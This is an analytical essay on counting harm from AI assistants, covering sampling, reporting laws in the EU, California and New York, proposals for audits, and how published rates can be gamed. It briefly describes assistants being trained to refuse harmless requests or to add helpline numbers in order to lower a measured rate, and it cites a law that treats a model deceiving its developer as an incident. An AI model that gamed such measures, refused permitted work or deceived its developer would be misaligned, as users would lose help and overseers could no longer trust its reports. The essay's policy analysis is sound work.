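Suppose two assistants each cause harm in 0.1% of conversations. One developer's classifier catches 90% of the cases and the other's catches 30%. If neither classifier has false alarms and neither developer corrects for missed cases, they will publish rates of 0.09% and 0.03%, and the more careful developer's assistant will seem three times as dangerous. That developer will also have created evidence for anyone who wants to sue it, as Instagram did with its 2021 survey of bad experiences.

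A developer can also lower its reported rate by changing the definition of harm. In the Claude audit, the rate of reality distortion potential was 0.48% for moderate and severe cases together and 0.076% for severe cases alone. A company that counted both one year and only severe cases the next could announce an 84% fall without changing its product. The switch would be hard to challenge because either definition is defensible. Bejar's dispute with Meta was largely about who should define a bad experience.

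### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

| Law | Applies from | What developers must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
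| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. The duty on the most capable general-purpose models covers those behind the leading assistants. It has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

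Providers of high-risk systems will also have to carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively collecting data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation signed in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't change the date for the articles on monitoring and incident reporting, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists them as applying to some products since August 2026. But the postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so it's hard to see who could be subject to these duties before December 2027.

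Most conversations with a general assistant will probably not fall under the high-risk rules. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, but not answering a question about a rash or a failing marriage.

The two American laws cover even less of the harm in ordinary use. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, which applies to companies that train models with a very large amount of computing power. A critical safety incident can be any of these:

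- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, where the risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

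One teenager's suicide or one patient's poisoning would not normally qualify. A company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model has no duty to report. Members of the public can send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only those from developers. Its first annual summary is due from January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

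New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, and its annual summaries start in 2028. Both states require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

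None of these laws requires developers to estimate from a random sample how often their assistants harm people, or governments to survey the public. The EU's monitoring duty comes closest, because a log audit would be one sensible way to fulfil it. As enacted in 2025, another Californian law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more users are in danger, but also if the chatbot gains users or gets better at recognising distress.

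Lawmakers also dropped plans for outside audits. The final RAISE Act omits an audit requirement that was in earlier versions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Those auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not how many people were harmed.

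### Proposals for more reports, and one for a rate

Most proposals would collect more reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants to require companies to report certain incidents and let professionals, journalists and the public report others. It argues that each channel misses too much by itself. In American health care, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET wants an independent body to receive all the reports and a separate board to investigate the most significant incidents.

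Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a reporting system like the ones for side effects of medicines. Its main reason is that the most serious risks often appear only after release, when companies hold most of the information. It adds that a government could start small and expand later.

Either system would probably reveal new problems sooner, but an agency with 5,000 reports still wouldn't know whether they came from 5,000 harmful conversations or five million.

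Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

1. whether the system is for learning or for holding companies to account
2. who reports, and to whom
3. whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
4. whether it includes near misses and hazards, or only actual harm
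5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters can stay anonymous
7. what happens after a report arrives

Who runs the count affects most of the other choices, because people who expect punishment don't volunteer their mistakes. American pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally can't use those reports against them. NASA has received more than two million reports. But a similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so a neutral recipient doesn't guarantee that many will take part.

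Wei and Heim also show how companies exploit vague rules. When American regulators asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same defect. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. A developer with a loosely worded duty to report "serious" harm could exploit the wording in a similar way. The seven choices don't supply a denominator either, since they all concern reports.

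In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that AI companies publish rates of harmful output in transparency reports like those of social media companies. For each kind of harmful output, a company would report its definition, its detection method, how often the output occurred, what the company did about it and how well that worked. They argue that the cost is manageable because estimating a frequency requires only a small sample. For example, software could pick out medical conversations and a doctor could judge the advice.

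A "small" sample is enough to measure common errors, but a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 takes a sample of nearly a million to measure well. The essay also leaves the counting to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist because of the cost and the legal risk, and want legislators to compel them if necessary. Even then, the companies would choose the definitions unless the law set them.

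### Who could run the count

The police don't run the surveys used to check their figures. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics is responsible for the victimization survey, and the Census Bureau conducts the interviews. In England and Wales, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, ran the survey until 2012. The Office for National Statistics then took over, after a review of public trust in crime figures.

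Moving a survey to a separate office doesn't fully protect it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics is part of the Justice Department, and in 2005 the department's political appointees told the bureau's director, Lawrence Greenfeld, to cut a finding from a press release. A supplement to the crime survey had found that police treated black and Hispanic drivers more harshly than white drivers during traffic stops. Greenfeld refused to cut the finding and soon lost his post.

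For harm from AI assistants, there are at least four possible arrangements:

| Who counts | Independence | Access | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Every log it keeps | Lowest | No new readers |
| Outside assessors in the company | Partial, since the company agrees the terms | Whatever the agreement allows | Moderate | A few new readers |
| A regulator with its own sample | Strong against the company, weaker against politicians | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, but it can charge developers | Officials may read private conversations |
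| A statistical agency with a survey | Strongest, if the law protects it | No logs, but users of every assistant and people who use none | Probably highest | People can refuse to answer |

**Company self-audits** can start immediately, and almost everything now known about harm in private conversations comes from them. But a company can stop doing them. For example, no law requires OpenAI to update its October 2025 estimates.

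**Outside assessors** are new. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had much the same access as Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

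These assessors are less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic and OpenAI invited them, whereas a bank can't choose or refuse its regulator. All four organisations are also better known for testing models or studying their inner workings than for counting harm among users. But a team of six could read a stratified sample of 11,000 conversations in a little over two weeks, assuming three minutes per conversation, or 550 hours in total.

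In 2022 the accounting firm EY examined Meta's published figures on harmful content and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly. But EY checked them against Meta's own definitions, so its approval couldn't resolve Bejar's complaint. Assessors who count harm should therefore draw the sample themselves and agree the definitions before anyone sees the results. Users' details and trade secrets could be redacted, but the rate of harm should always be published.

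**A regulator** can demand access that assessors have to negotiate. The police inspectorate for England and Wales showed the value of such access in 2014, when it sampled reports from the public in all 43 police forces and checked which ones officers had recorded as crimes. It estimated that the police were failing to record 19% of reported crimes and 26% of reported sexual offences. It found these omissions by starting with calls and other first contacts, because a sample of recorded crimes would not have included them.

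The EU's AI Office could probably do something similar. The Digital Omnibus put it in charge of assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can order a company to keep data and provide access to it, and it can inspect the company's premises and appoint outside auditors. It can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, but the act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people whether or not an assistant counts as high-risk, so a random sample of conversations would be relevant evidence. If officials read the sample on the company's systems, they wouldn't need to build a government archive of people's private chats.

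Regulators also have incentives not to count harms. Wei and Heim point out that an agency may avoid asking for reports if a large number would make it look bad. An agency that has just approved a product, or whose minister wants to attract AI companies, may not want to know how many people the product harms.

A statistical agency could run the count without the companies' cooperation. Adding questions to an existing survey, as the British did with fraud, would save money. In a survey the size of the American one, a harm that affected 0.1% of people would produce around 240 true cases. But mistaken answers could outnumber those, and the survey would miss harm that people don't notice, so it can't replace an audit.

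It is probably most practical for the company to run the classifiers, for assessors or a regulator to draw the sample and check the judgements, and for a statistical agency to run a survey that the others don't control. Checking the judgements takes much less work than repeating the whole audit. Suppose a company's reviewers find harm in 30 of 200 flagged conversations, and outsiders who reread all 200 without seeing those verdicts find it in 45. If the 200 are typical and the outsiders are right, the company's rate for flagged conversations is a third too low.

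Developers would also need some protection from the legal consequences of measuring harm. A law could fine a company for failing to measure harm rather than for finding it. It could also keep the audit's analysis out of private lawsuits, as a 2005 American law does for hospitals that share analyses of medical errors with approved safety organisations. Patients can still obtain their medical records under that law, and users should likewise be able to obtain their conversations. A company could label every embarrassing document as part of the audit, so the protection should cover only work whose results the company publishes.

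### Gaming, comparison and cost

One objection to published rates is that companies will improve the rate instead of the product. A developer could train its assistant to add a helpline number to every sad conversation because the classifier looks for one. It could also make the assistant refuse anything that looks risky, including harmless questions. Both are likely if the rate affects sales or fines.

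To make the count harder to game, the team that trains the assistant shouldn't have access to the classifier that judges it, and people should read a fresh random sample each time. Publishing the rate of needless refusals next to the rate of harm would show whether an assistant had reduced harm by refusing reasonable requests. A company could still manipulate the results, but a complaint count is easier to manipulate because a company can lower it by hiding the complaint form.

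Another objection is that rates from different companies aren't comparable. That is true of overall rates. Suppose 20% of one assistant's conversations are about health and 0.5% of those are harmful, while 80% of a rival's are about health and 0.25% of those are harmful. If all the harm is in health conversations, the overall rates are 0.1% and 0.2%. The rival looks twice as dangerous, even though its health conversations are harmful half as often.

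Publishing rates by topic solves much of this problem. Statisticians can also recalculate both overall rates for the same mix of topics. If half of all conversations were about health, the rates would be 0.25% for the first assistant and 0.125% for its rival. The companies might still have different users within each topic and judge conversations differently. To measure how much their judgements differ, the same outside reviewers could read a few hundred conversations from each company. Even without that review, readers can compare a company's rate with its own rate from the year before.

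Small firms have more reason than large ones to complain about cost, because the necessary sample depends on how rare the harm is and hardly at all on the size of the company. But a basic audit is affordable. A clinician would need 150 hours to read 3,000 random conversations at three minutes each, which would cost $15,000 at $100 an hour. If the clinician finds no harm and misses none, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Slingshot AI, which is far smaller than OpenAI, screened 20,000 conversations with its mental-health chatbot, and its psychologists had to review only 344 of them.

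Exempting companies from audits because their revenue is low would be a mistake. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That may make sense for catastrophic risks, since training the largest models is so expensive, but a small company can run a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers. Audit requirements would be better based on the number of users and the subjects they discuss.

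### The least a developer should publish

For each kind of harm it counts, a developer could publish a table like this one, here with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Advice to stop or change a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor or pharmacist |
| What this measures | A risk marker, not an injury |
| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Conversations covered | 200 million, from consumer accounts |
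| Use left out | Business accounts, deleted and temporary chats (about 30% of all conversations) |
| Random sample | 1,000,000 conversations screened by a classifier |
| Read by people | 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations |
| Cases found | 153 flagged and 1 unflagged |
| Estimated rate, after weighting | 0.10% of conversations (95% interval 0.08–0.15%) |
| Share of users affected | 1% |
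| Share of cases the classifier caught | About 90%, but possibly as low as 60% |
| Rate under the previous definition | 0.09% |
| Confirmed complaints about this harm | 400, or about one for every 500 cases |
| Who drew the sample and judged it | Outside assessors drew it, and two doctors judged each case |
| Redactions or delays | None |

OpenAI's October 2025 table gave no sample size, confidence interval or classifier error rates, so outsiders can't rule out that the reported 0.07% of users is really 0.03% or 0.2%.

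A company that finds no cases should publish the highest rate consistent with that result. For example, if it finds none in a simple random sample of 11,000 conversations, it should report a rate "below 0.03%". It should also publish its rates on fixed dates, so that it can't wait for a quarter when they are low.

No authority yet requires such a table. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, and could add these rows to the template. The template would apply only to high-risk systems, but a developer that fills in the table for one product could easily do the same for its general assistant.
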